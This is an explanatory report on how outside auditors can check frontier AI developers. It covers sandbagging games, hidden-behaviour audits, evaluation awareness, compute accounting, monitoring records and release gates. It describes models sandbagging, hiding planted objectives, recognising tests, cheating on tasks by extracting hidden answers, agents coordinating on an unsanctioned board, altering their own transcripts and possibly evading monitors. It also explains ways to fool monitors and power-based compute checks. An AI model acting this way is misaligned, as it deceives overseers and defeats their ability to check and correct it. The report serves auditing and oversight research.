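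Tampering can also damage a model, so when a tampered model stops refusing, an auditor should check that it still gives competent answers. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing many tampering attacks and defences, measures both harmfulness and general ability after each attack.

### Can auditors catch a model that underperforms on purpose?

In the unlearning experiments, everyone knew what the developers had tried to remove. Sandbagging is harder to catch because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that AISI ran with two partners. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.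 A blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models and had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and studying activations, but could not train the models. They correctly classified one of the five models. The only model they reported as fit for deployment, Cedar, was sandbagging. The red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. The blue team was also 95% confident that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, because it performed worse than they expected of a large model. Yew was a copy of the small, honest model they were using for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing.

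In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on one correct worked example raised its scores so much that the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time before fine-tuning any model on those. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

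The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the extra training behind that figure apparently did more than remove the sandbagging. It also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, so the blue team kept suspecting that model. Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it is much less reliable for proving that a model was sandbagging. This doesn't matter for many audits, because an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one.

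The training example has to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would have missed a model like Oak, which sandbagged only on selected tasks. An auditor therefore needs time to fine-tune the model on every ability that matters.

Ten models (including five from a practice round) and a single blue team are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. But a real sandbagger might leave a clue by reasoning in writing about underperforming, which these models had no need to do because the red team trained them directly to underperform.

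### Does a look inside help to find hidden behaviour?

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four teams with different access to a model searched for its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how much the access contributed, because the teams also differ in skill and luck. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

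AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses per run.

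With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second model to write many varied prompts:

- Letting the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message instead of its own reached 53.2%.
- Writing the opening words of its answer for it reached 51.6%.

White-box tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. With one tool, which changed the model's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3% because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed those false leads.

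Auditors may still need access to a model's internals. The auditing agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model and often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case, a tool that breaks activations into readable features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming tests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed it. A skilled person or a stronger agent might have done better. The planted behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than tendencies that arise gradually in ordinary training.

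The details of the black-box tools may matter more for negotiations over access. All three require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. A company that offers auditors "API access" may therefore be withholding the access required for the effective tools that need the fewest resources.

Black-box tools have done badly at detecting rare behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of up to 32 billion parameters trained to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. Automated audits could not reliably tell these models from models without this training until the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Even when the auditor knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, the evidence was ambiguous, because the smallest model without this training also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.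 By contrast, the red-teaming agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. The success of such tests probably depends on how often the behaviour appears in conversation, which an auditor of a real model doesn't know beforehand.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Apollo Research calls a model's ability to recognise a test and adapt to it "evaluation awareness", and it has become more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model, and that models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed, according to its *Scheming research*.

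The 3/n bound shows how much test recognition can weaken the evidence. Suppose a model recognises 20.6% of 10,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, however it would behave in real use. If the auditor can identify and discard them, 7,940 clean tests remain and the bound rises only from 0.03% to 0.038%. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, 100 remain and the bound is 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Auditors could manage recognition at today's measured rates if they could tell which tests the model had recognised, but they often can't.

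One response is to make the tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. They also studied whether the models could tell such tests from real use. Even a perfect simulation might not fool a model, because a request that would tempt a misaligned model is suspicious wherever it appears. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that fooling models will get harder, because disguising a test's format should help less with larger models.

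Auditors can also try to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They can ask it, but its answer doesn't show whether it had noticed while doing the original task. They can read its chain of thought if the company lets them, though a model may recognise a test without writing so. Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models they tested but not of GPT-5. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such reasoning. The paper warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read.

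To check whether a model internally distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones, the auditor needs its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a direction in the model's activation space that separates the two kinds of prompt. The auditor runs a prompt through the model, takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each token's activations by the probe's direction to get a score, and averages the scores. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* repeated this at every layer to find where the signal was strongest.

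A probe can mislead an auditor. In the sandbagging game, a deception probe gave clearly higher scores on Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Their caution was reasonable, because similar probes also fired on harmless double negatives. A probe for evaluation awareness might likewise respond to exam-like wording. An auditor testing a real model has no independent record of when the model recognised a test, and so has little to check the probe against.

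*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises a test, while rarely mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers can use the presence or absence of the marker on each prompt to check their methods for detecting test awareness. However, a method that works on this model may not work on one that developed its awareness in ordinary training.

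An auditor with internal access can also add a direction to the model's activations to steer it towards treating a test as real use, and see whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it, which suggests that ordinary tests make aware models look too safe. But Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models, so auditors can't apply a standard correction. Steering can also produce behaviour that would never occur naturally, like the false confessions in AuditBench. If a model behaves worse when steered, the auditor has good reason to distrust the tests run without steering, but unchanged behaviour doesn't show that those tests are reliable, because the steering may not have worked.

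### Is the final checkpoint too late?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, and some had less than a week. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that this is insufficient for three reasons. First, some of the worst risks may arise while only the company's own staff use the model. For example, it might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Third, evaluation awareness makes the final test's results weaker evidence.

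These reasons support different remedies. If the danger is internal use, the auditor should test the model before staff start using it, but doesn't need a series of checkpoints. If the danger lies in monitoring and procedures, testing more checkpoints won't reveal it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated for days on an unsanctioned message board. A test of one model on its own would be unlikely to reproduce that. Only evaluation awareness, and concealment more generally, gives the auditor a reason to compare checkpoints from the same training run.

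Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) develops that argument. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and auditors can't follow its reasoning. Partway through training, it may not yet meet both conditions. Suppose tests find covert behaviour in 0% of cases early in training, 8% in the middle and 0% at the end. An auditor who sees all three results knows to look further for covert behaviour, but would have no reason to if they saw only the last. To find out whether training removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it, the auditor also needs training records.

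Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that it might be undetectable throughout. It argues that a plausible chance of catching a scheming model justifies such assessments, but it also plans to carry them out itself, so it has an interest in the answer.

Testing can expose trade secrets, because auditors need the raw reasoning of many checkpoints and a competitor with enough of that text could use it to train a rival model. Apollo suggests keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave. The methods are also immature, which is harder to fix. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows whether the tests would catch one. Outsiders can't improve the tests without the access that companies hesitate to give. Delay is less of a problem, because only testing the final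 checkpoint holds up the release. Earlier tests can run alongside training, though the company's engineers still have to support them.

A less demanding arrangement is for the evaluator to send a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its own checkpoints before returning the transcripts. Developers could start this right away, but the evaluator couldn't follow up on a strange answer and would have to trust the developer about which checkpoints it had tested. Another compromise, proposed by the UK AI Security Institute, is to test when risk is likely to have risen, such as when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks or when a released system gains new tools. This would save effort, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that outside assessment is particularly valuable near dangerous capability thresholds. However, a model's willingness to deceive could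 change without any jump in its abilities, and a capability trigger would miss that.

Some of this access already exists. When Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it tested a representative final checkpoint alongside previous checkpoints and older models. Developers could modestly extend this by giving evaluators API access to a few more checkpoints from the same run and letting them choose which. This would expose far less than opening the training data, and it would begin to show whether testing earlier checkpoints reveals anything that testing the final one misses.

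## What do technical records show that tests cannot?

An auditor needs the company's technical records to check claims about the past, such as which filters were running last March or how many times the company repeated a test before it published the score. Brundage and colleagues list eight kinds of these records under the heading "system information".

| Record | A claim it can confirm | How it can mislead |
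|---|---|---|
| Model specifications: system prompts, settings, summaries of training data | The company tested the model with the same system prompt that customers get | Someone may have changed the live settings since |
| Model families and lineage, including checkpoint histories | The released model descends from the tested checkpoint | The history may leave out side branches, such as a version for internal use |
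| Architecture and training documentation | Training did not reward a particular behaviour | Engineers may have changed the reward partway through the run |
| Evaluation results and artifacts: prompts, scoring rules, logs of answers | The published score follows from the model's answers | The company may hand over only the runs it reported |
| System documentation | Every request passes through a filter | Some customers or internal tools may have an exemption |
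| Monitoring systems, including dashboards | Staff can see a certain kind of misuse as it happens | An empty dashboard may mean that no data is reaching it |
| System logs | A safeguard was active during an incident | Logs contain only the events that engineers chose to record |
| Compute accounting records | The declared training runs account for the computing power used | A training run can appear under the label "research" |

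People write specifications and documentation, often in advance, so these mostly show what was planned. Machines produce logs automatically as they run, which makes logs better evidence of what happened. An auditor learns most by comparing the two. If the documentation says that every request passes through a filter, but one day's logs contain 10 million requests and only 9.2 million filter decisions, the company needs to explain why 800,000 requests have no logged decision. Gomez and colleagues think the main advantage of auditing the systems around a model is that the auditor finds out whether controls and logging work in live operation.

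Lineage and training records matter most when someone uses evidence about an old model to assess a new one. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier models, partly because its architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways that were critical to risk. Tests of the new model can't establish that no such changes were made. If OpenAI had started to reward the model for finishing tasks by any means, test scores might hardly have changed, and only the training records would show the new incentive.

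The same records help investigators after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of AI incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the misbehaviour stems from particular reinforcement learning runs. System logs can show which safeguards were active. To trace the misbehaviour to its origin, investigators need training records and probably checkpoints from before and after the suspect run. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

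### How does an auditor check the company's own evaluation?

For example, a company's safety framework might require stronger safeguards once a model solves 20% of 400 hacking tasks, and the company might report that its model solved 19%.

The auditor starts by asking for the complete logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide these into three parts in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The inputs are everything the model had before it started, including its instructions and tools. The execution is the sequence of reasoning, actions and responses from the environment. The outputs are the final answer, the scoring rule and the grader's decision. Which parts an auditor needs depends on the question. To decide whether a model cheated, for instance, the auditor needs the full instructions, because an action that is a clever solution in one task may be a forbidden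 shortcut in another.

An auditor who has the stored answers and the scoring rule can rescore the test without using the model. This takes little effort and can catch errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks.

Next, the auditor picks 100 of the 400 tasks at random and reruns them under the same conditions. The company's logs show that the model solved 19 of these. In the rerun, it solves 18 of those 19, plus 12 that it had failed, for a total of 30. If only chance separated the two runs, tasks would switch from failure to success about as often as the reverse, and a split as lopsided as 12 to 1 would occur about three times in 1,000. Comparing task by task gives a clearer answer than comparing totals because it removes the luck of which tasks the auditor drew.

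The discrepancy doesn't prove dishonesty. The company may have used a worse harness or a different checkpoint. It may also have run the test several times and published the lowest score. If the model's true average is 22% and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a single run has a 16% chance of scoring below the 20% threshold. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is 82%, so the published score could be misleading even if every run was genuine.

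An auditor looks for unreported runs by comparing the evaluation results with the records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. An entry without a matching result needs an explanation, which is often innocent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a paper on training AI systems, discloses that the project used more computing power than its reported runs required, because it also ran preliminary experiments, failed or cancelled jobs, relaunches and additional runs. An auditor would want to know whether the company decided which runs to count before or after it saw the scores.

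Rerunning a flawed test repeats the flaw, so someone also has to read the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent included with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had examples from the test in its instructions. The researchers discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and repeating the evaluation would have produced much the same inflated score.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of that test and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents had almost never solved the removed tasks in all five attempts, so removing them would have nearly doubled the average whether or not they were faulty.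 The correction is therefore only as sound as the evidence that each task was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand, and an auditor should do the same for any task a company excludes, because a company could also raise its score by calling hard tasks broken.

### When the transcripts change the headline

How an evaluator counts cheating can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

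| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

An auditor who saw only passes and failures would have had no reason to doubt the highest figure, which is at least 24 times the lowest. The transcripts did not establish the correct figure, however. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may make the estimate too low. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that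 the model was not far ahead of competing models.

An agent's log can run to a million tokens, so auditors usually have another AI model read most of it, and that model makes mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the model's judgments against human ones. How accurate the model has to be depends on the claim. An auditor looking for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms because a person can check each one, but a missed case could be serious. An auditor estimating how often a behaviour occurs has to control both false alarms and missed cases.

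### Do the declared training runs add up?

Testing the models a company has disclosed can't confirm its claim that it has no undisclosed large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that compute accounting can confirm this in principle, if verified work adds up to the total capacity of the company's chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula for total computation: the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. The auditor can take these inputs from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics.

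Consider 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that work for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.07 × 10^25 operations

The company's declared runs total 1.7 × 10^25, which leaves about 3.7 × 10^24 unexplained. But the answer depends heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Total operations | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
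| 33% | 1.71 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 35% | 1.81 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 2.07 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 2.33 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Lowering utilisation from 40% to 35% reduces the total by an eighth but the gap by more than two-thirds, because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. Each percentage point equals about 5 × 10^23 operations. The auditor therefore has to know average utilisation to within about two points to notice a hidden run of 10^24 operations, and to within a fifth of a point to notice a run of 10^23.

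The unexplained 3.7 × 10^24 operations are therefore not yet a finding. The auditor should measure utilisation job by job and report the gap as a range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. The company's own estimate needs checking, because a company with something to hide would want the auditor to accept 35%. But if the chips ran at 33%, an auditor who assumed 45% to be safe would accuse an honest company of hiding 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

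Whether the gap matters also depends on the claim being audited. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, this cluster would need almost five months of uninterrupted work to reach that figure, so one month's gap could not hide such a run. But compute accounting would almost certainly miss a small fine-tuning run. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/150,000 of the gap.

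### What counts as a declared operation?

Even an honest company's totals may not match. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the 20,000-chip case, if the 40% includes repeated operations and the declared total doesn't, repetition of just 22% would explain the whole gap. The auditor has to include repeated operations in both totals or leave them out of both.

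The declaration also has to include experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of this went on the final training runs of released models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analysed the logs of the speech model Moshi and found an even smaller share, with less than 4% going on final training and 71% on designing the architecture and tuning its settings. If a company declares only its released models, most of its computing power will look unexplained. If it declares everything else as "experiments", that category is large enough to hide a major run, so the auditor needs to sample the jobs within it.

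A company could also close the gap by overstating the compute used in the runs it declares. The auditor can check for this by calculating how much compute each run should have needed. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the European Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute, one based on how the hardware was used and the other on the model's architecture. By the six-operations rule, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens needed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which matches the declaration above. If the training documentation described a model half that size, about half the declared operations would be unaccounted for. The rule works less well for unusual designs, and *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the European Union, discusses the difficulty of such estimates for complex architectures.

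### How far has compute accounting come?

All these calculations rely on logs from the company's own software. That may be enough at AAL-2, where the auditor is looking for carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive could falsify the logs. Baker and colleagues therefore describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips:

- The auditor counts the hours for which chips were active, then works out how many hours the declared runs would have needed if the company had run them efficiently.
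- The auditor estimates the number of operations from measurements such as power use, and limits how many repeated operations the company may claim.
- The auditor checks whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work.

Recent measurements suggest that power draw alone is weak evidence against an operator determined to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work with unusually little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the meter will still show a reading that the declared work alone could have produced.

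They calculated an upper bound on the hidden work, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the bound was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The worst case combines the conditions most favourable to hiding work, which might not all be achievable at once, but a schedule designed to match an honest run's energy use could still hide at least 0.41 on the same measure. With the tightest restrictions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. Those restrictions can include letting the auditor rerun declared work under the operating conditions observed on site.

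If 0.059 also applied to the 20,000-chip cluster, it would amount to about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as the gap at 40% utilisation. Even this figure assumes that the power meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which the auditor would have to establish separately.

Other researchers try to recognise training from a chip's physical behaviour. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that readings from sensors built into the chip reliably reveal language-model training when the operator is honest. An operator can disguise training by scattering small updates among ordinary queries, though this slows training. The operator's own software also reads the sensors, which is a more basic weakness. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 such records to train a classifier, and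 59 of its 93 training workloads were disguised as something else.

Measurements taken outside the chip don't rely on the operator's software, but realistic data is scarce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to test its method on simulated data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements of the current that an NVIDIA H200 chip draws, including during training hidden within declared customer use. Recognising what one chip is doing is still much easier than accounting for a frontier developer's work over a year. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as "medium" and gave a timescale of less than a year. That assessment now looks reasonable for a cooperative company but too optimistic for one that cheats.

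### What can monitoring records show about internal models?

While only a company's own staff use a model, monitoring records may be an outside auditor's only evidence of how it behaves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only in the full variety of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. With the underlying records, an auditor could check how long the model kept running after the first alert and whether the new monitoring was working when access resumed.

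The auditor has to know what the monitor covers to interpret such records. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that uses one of OpenAI's models to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and sends suspicious cases to people. The system reviews sessions after they end, so it can document harm but may be too late to prevent it. OpenAI said that it used the system across "standard" internal deployments, which leaves unclear whether other deployments are monitored. The auditor can check for missing sessions by comparing compute records, which list the jobs that ran, with the sessions that reached the monitor. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

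Auditors need to know a monitor's coverage and accuracy to interpret its count of incidents. If a monitor receives 90% of sessions and flags 60% of the bad ones among them, it catches 54% of all bad sessions. Twenty-seven confirmed incidents would then suggest about 50 in total. This estimate assumes that unmonitored sessions resemble monitored ones, which is doubtful if the company left them out because they were unusual, or if the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that it is unmonitored.

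A fall in the number of incidents is hard to interpret. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had detected the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade the monitor. To tell whether a model is behaving better or evading the monitor, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they don't usually get when they test a model before release.

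The model can also corrupt the record of what it did. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though the changes were small and limited to parts of those transcripts. An auditor investigating an agent should therefore compare its transcript with logs from machines the agent could not reach.

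## What do governance documents and signed statements prove?

Deployment logs can show when customers first got access to a model. An auditor needs the company's governance documents to learn who decided to release it, what that person had read and whether anyone objected. One document can show that a rule exists or that staff followed it once, but it takes a series of documents to show that they follow it routinely.

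| Document | What one copy can show | What a series can add |
|---|---|---|
| Process documents | The company has a rule, and someone has the job of applying it | Whether the company loosened the rule before a difficult launch |
| Board and committee minutes | Members discussed a decision on a certain date | Whether they have ever delayed a launch or asked for more tests |
| Internal reports | Staff wrote down a test result or an incident | Whether bad news reaches senior managers as quickly as good news |
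| Approval and escalation records | A named person approved one release | Whether approval always comes before launch |
| Earlier compliance reviews | A reviewer found a problem | Whether the company fixed it |
| Organisation charts | Who reported to whom on one date | Whether a safety team has shrunk or lost its independence |
| Written representations | A manager vouches for a fact | Whether the manager has stopped vouching for something |

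As at Equifax, a written rule may be poor evidence of what people do. Gomez and colleagues also cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Auditors also can't infer from a good outcome that a control works. US auditing rules require auditors to test a financial control directly, as the Center for Audit Quality (2019) explains, because error-free accounts don't prove that the control works. Likewise, a launch that harmed nobody doesn't show that the release gate worked, since the model may have been harmless anyway.

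A clean record proves more when the rule applies often. Suppose staff handled 400 safety escalations in a year, and an auditor checks 60 at random and finds no departures from the procedure. By the 3/n rule, staff probably departed from it less than about 5% of the time. But a company might release only six major models a year. The auditor can check all six and establish what happened that year, but a company that skipped the gate 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record over six releases.

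For rare decisions, the auditor learns more from cases where the developer had to give something up to follow the rule. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision, and for launches that went ahead despite concerns that the minutes record as unresolved. If the framework has never changed anything, either every model was comfortably safe or the framework doesn't constrain decisions, and the test results may help the auditor tell which.

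Minutes may understate disagreement. Homewood and colleagues note that a company's legal liability increases if a review reveals that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately. They also warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. In addition to the minutes, an auditor should therefore ask for the papers that committee members received.

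Organisation charts can help auditors resolve disagreements about who works where. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An auditor could probably settle most of the dispute with dated charts from June and August and a list of who did the team's work in each month. Interviews could test whether the charts are accurate.

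### How far can an auditor rely on a signed statement?

The PCAOB, which regulates the financial auditors of US public companies, treats management's representations as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures (AS 2805, formerly AU 333). Under the international standard, ISA 580, written representations are likewise necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. If an auditor finds evidence that contradicts a representation, AS 2805 requires the auditor to investigate and to reconsider how far to trust management's other representations.

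Auditors still insist on the letter because some facts are hard to establish any other way. No document can prove that a company has handed over all its minutes, so the auditor asks management to confirm it in writing. PCAOB's *AI 21* ("AI" for "auditing interpretation") explains that letters ordinarily also cover violations and possible violations of the law. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly ask management to confirm that the company has disclosed every known departure from its safety framework. If management refuses to sign, that affects the opinion the auditor can give.

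A signed letter is useful only if its claims are specific enough for evidence to disprove. A single email could disprove "the committee reviewed the results for this checkpoint on 12 August, and no customer had access before 20 August", but almost nothing could disprove "we followed our safety framework". The signatory also has to be someone who would know whether the claims are true, and ISA 580 directs auditors to managers with knowledge of the matters concerned.

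Letters also go out of date. PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* requires a former auditor to obtain an updated letter before reissuing an old report alongside newer accounts. A letter about an AI model may need updating much sooner, because it doesn't cover a checkpoint the company trains a week later.

This matters most at AAL-1, where, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors take the company's representations "largely at face value". A financial auditor who did that on an important matter would violate both standards. An AAL-1 report should therefore separate what the auditor tested from what rests only on management's signed statements. US law also forbids a company's officers from misleading its financial auditors, but the penalty for misleading a voluntary AI auditor may depend on the contract.

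A detailed questionnaire improves on a general letter. In the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report that Gomez and colleagues describe, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. METR still had to trust the answers, but it could rate the evidence for each one as strong or limited.

### A release gate from start to finish

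OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a condition on deployment that an auditor could test. It defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

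In 2026 a model reached the higher threshold for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

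An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its framework would request these documents and expect the dates to run in this order:

| Step | Documents to request |
|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI sets the rule | The framework version then in force, its change history, and the advisory group's approval of the threat model |
| 2. Staff test Astra | The capabilities report, with test dates and the checkpoint tested |
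| 3. OpenAI determines that Astra has reached Critical | The written determination and any earlier drafts or warnings |
| 4. Development halts | The instruction to stop, and job scheduler records that confirm it |
| 5. OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | The approved standard for safeguards and security controls |
| 6. Staff show that the safeguards meet it | The safeguards report and the test results behind it |
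| 7. The advisory group makes a recommendation | Minutes, the papers members received, and any dissent |
| 8. Leadership decides | A dated decision by a named person |
| 9. Customers get access | Deployment logs |

The board committee's minutes should show when the committee learned of the decision and what it asked. Work on the model could resume somewhere between steps 5 and 9, depending on how the auditor reads the rule. OpenAI commits to halt only until it has *specified* a Critical standard, but the framework separately requires safeguards during development. On the stricter reading, those safeguards must be in place before work resumes.

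Few of these dates are public. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. The pause doesn't show whether all development of Astra stopped, or when OpenAI wrote down a Critical standard.

If the deployment logs show that customers had access on the 20th of a month and leadership approved the release on the 22nd, that is a breach, however good the safeguards were. Running training jobs for Astra after the determination, while no Critical standard existed, would also be a breach. Overruling the advisory group would not be a breach of procedure, because the framework allows leadership to do so. The auditor should still report the disagreement and closely examine whether the safeguards were sufficient.

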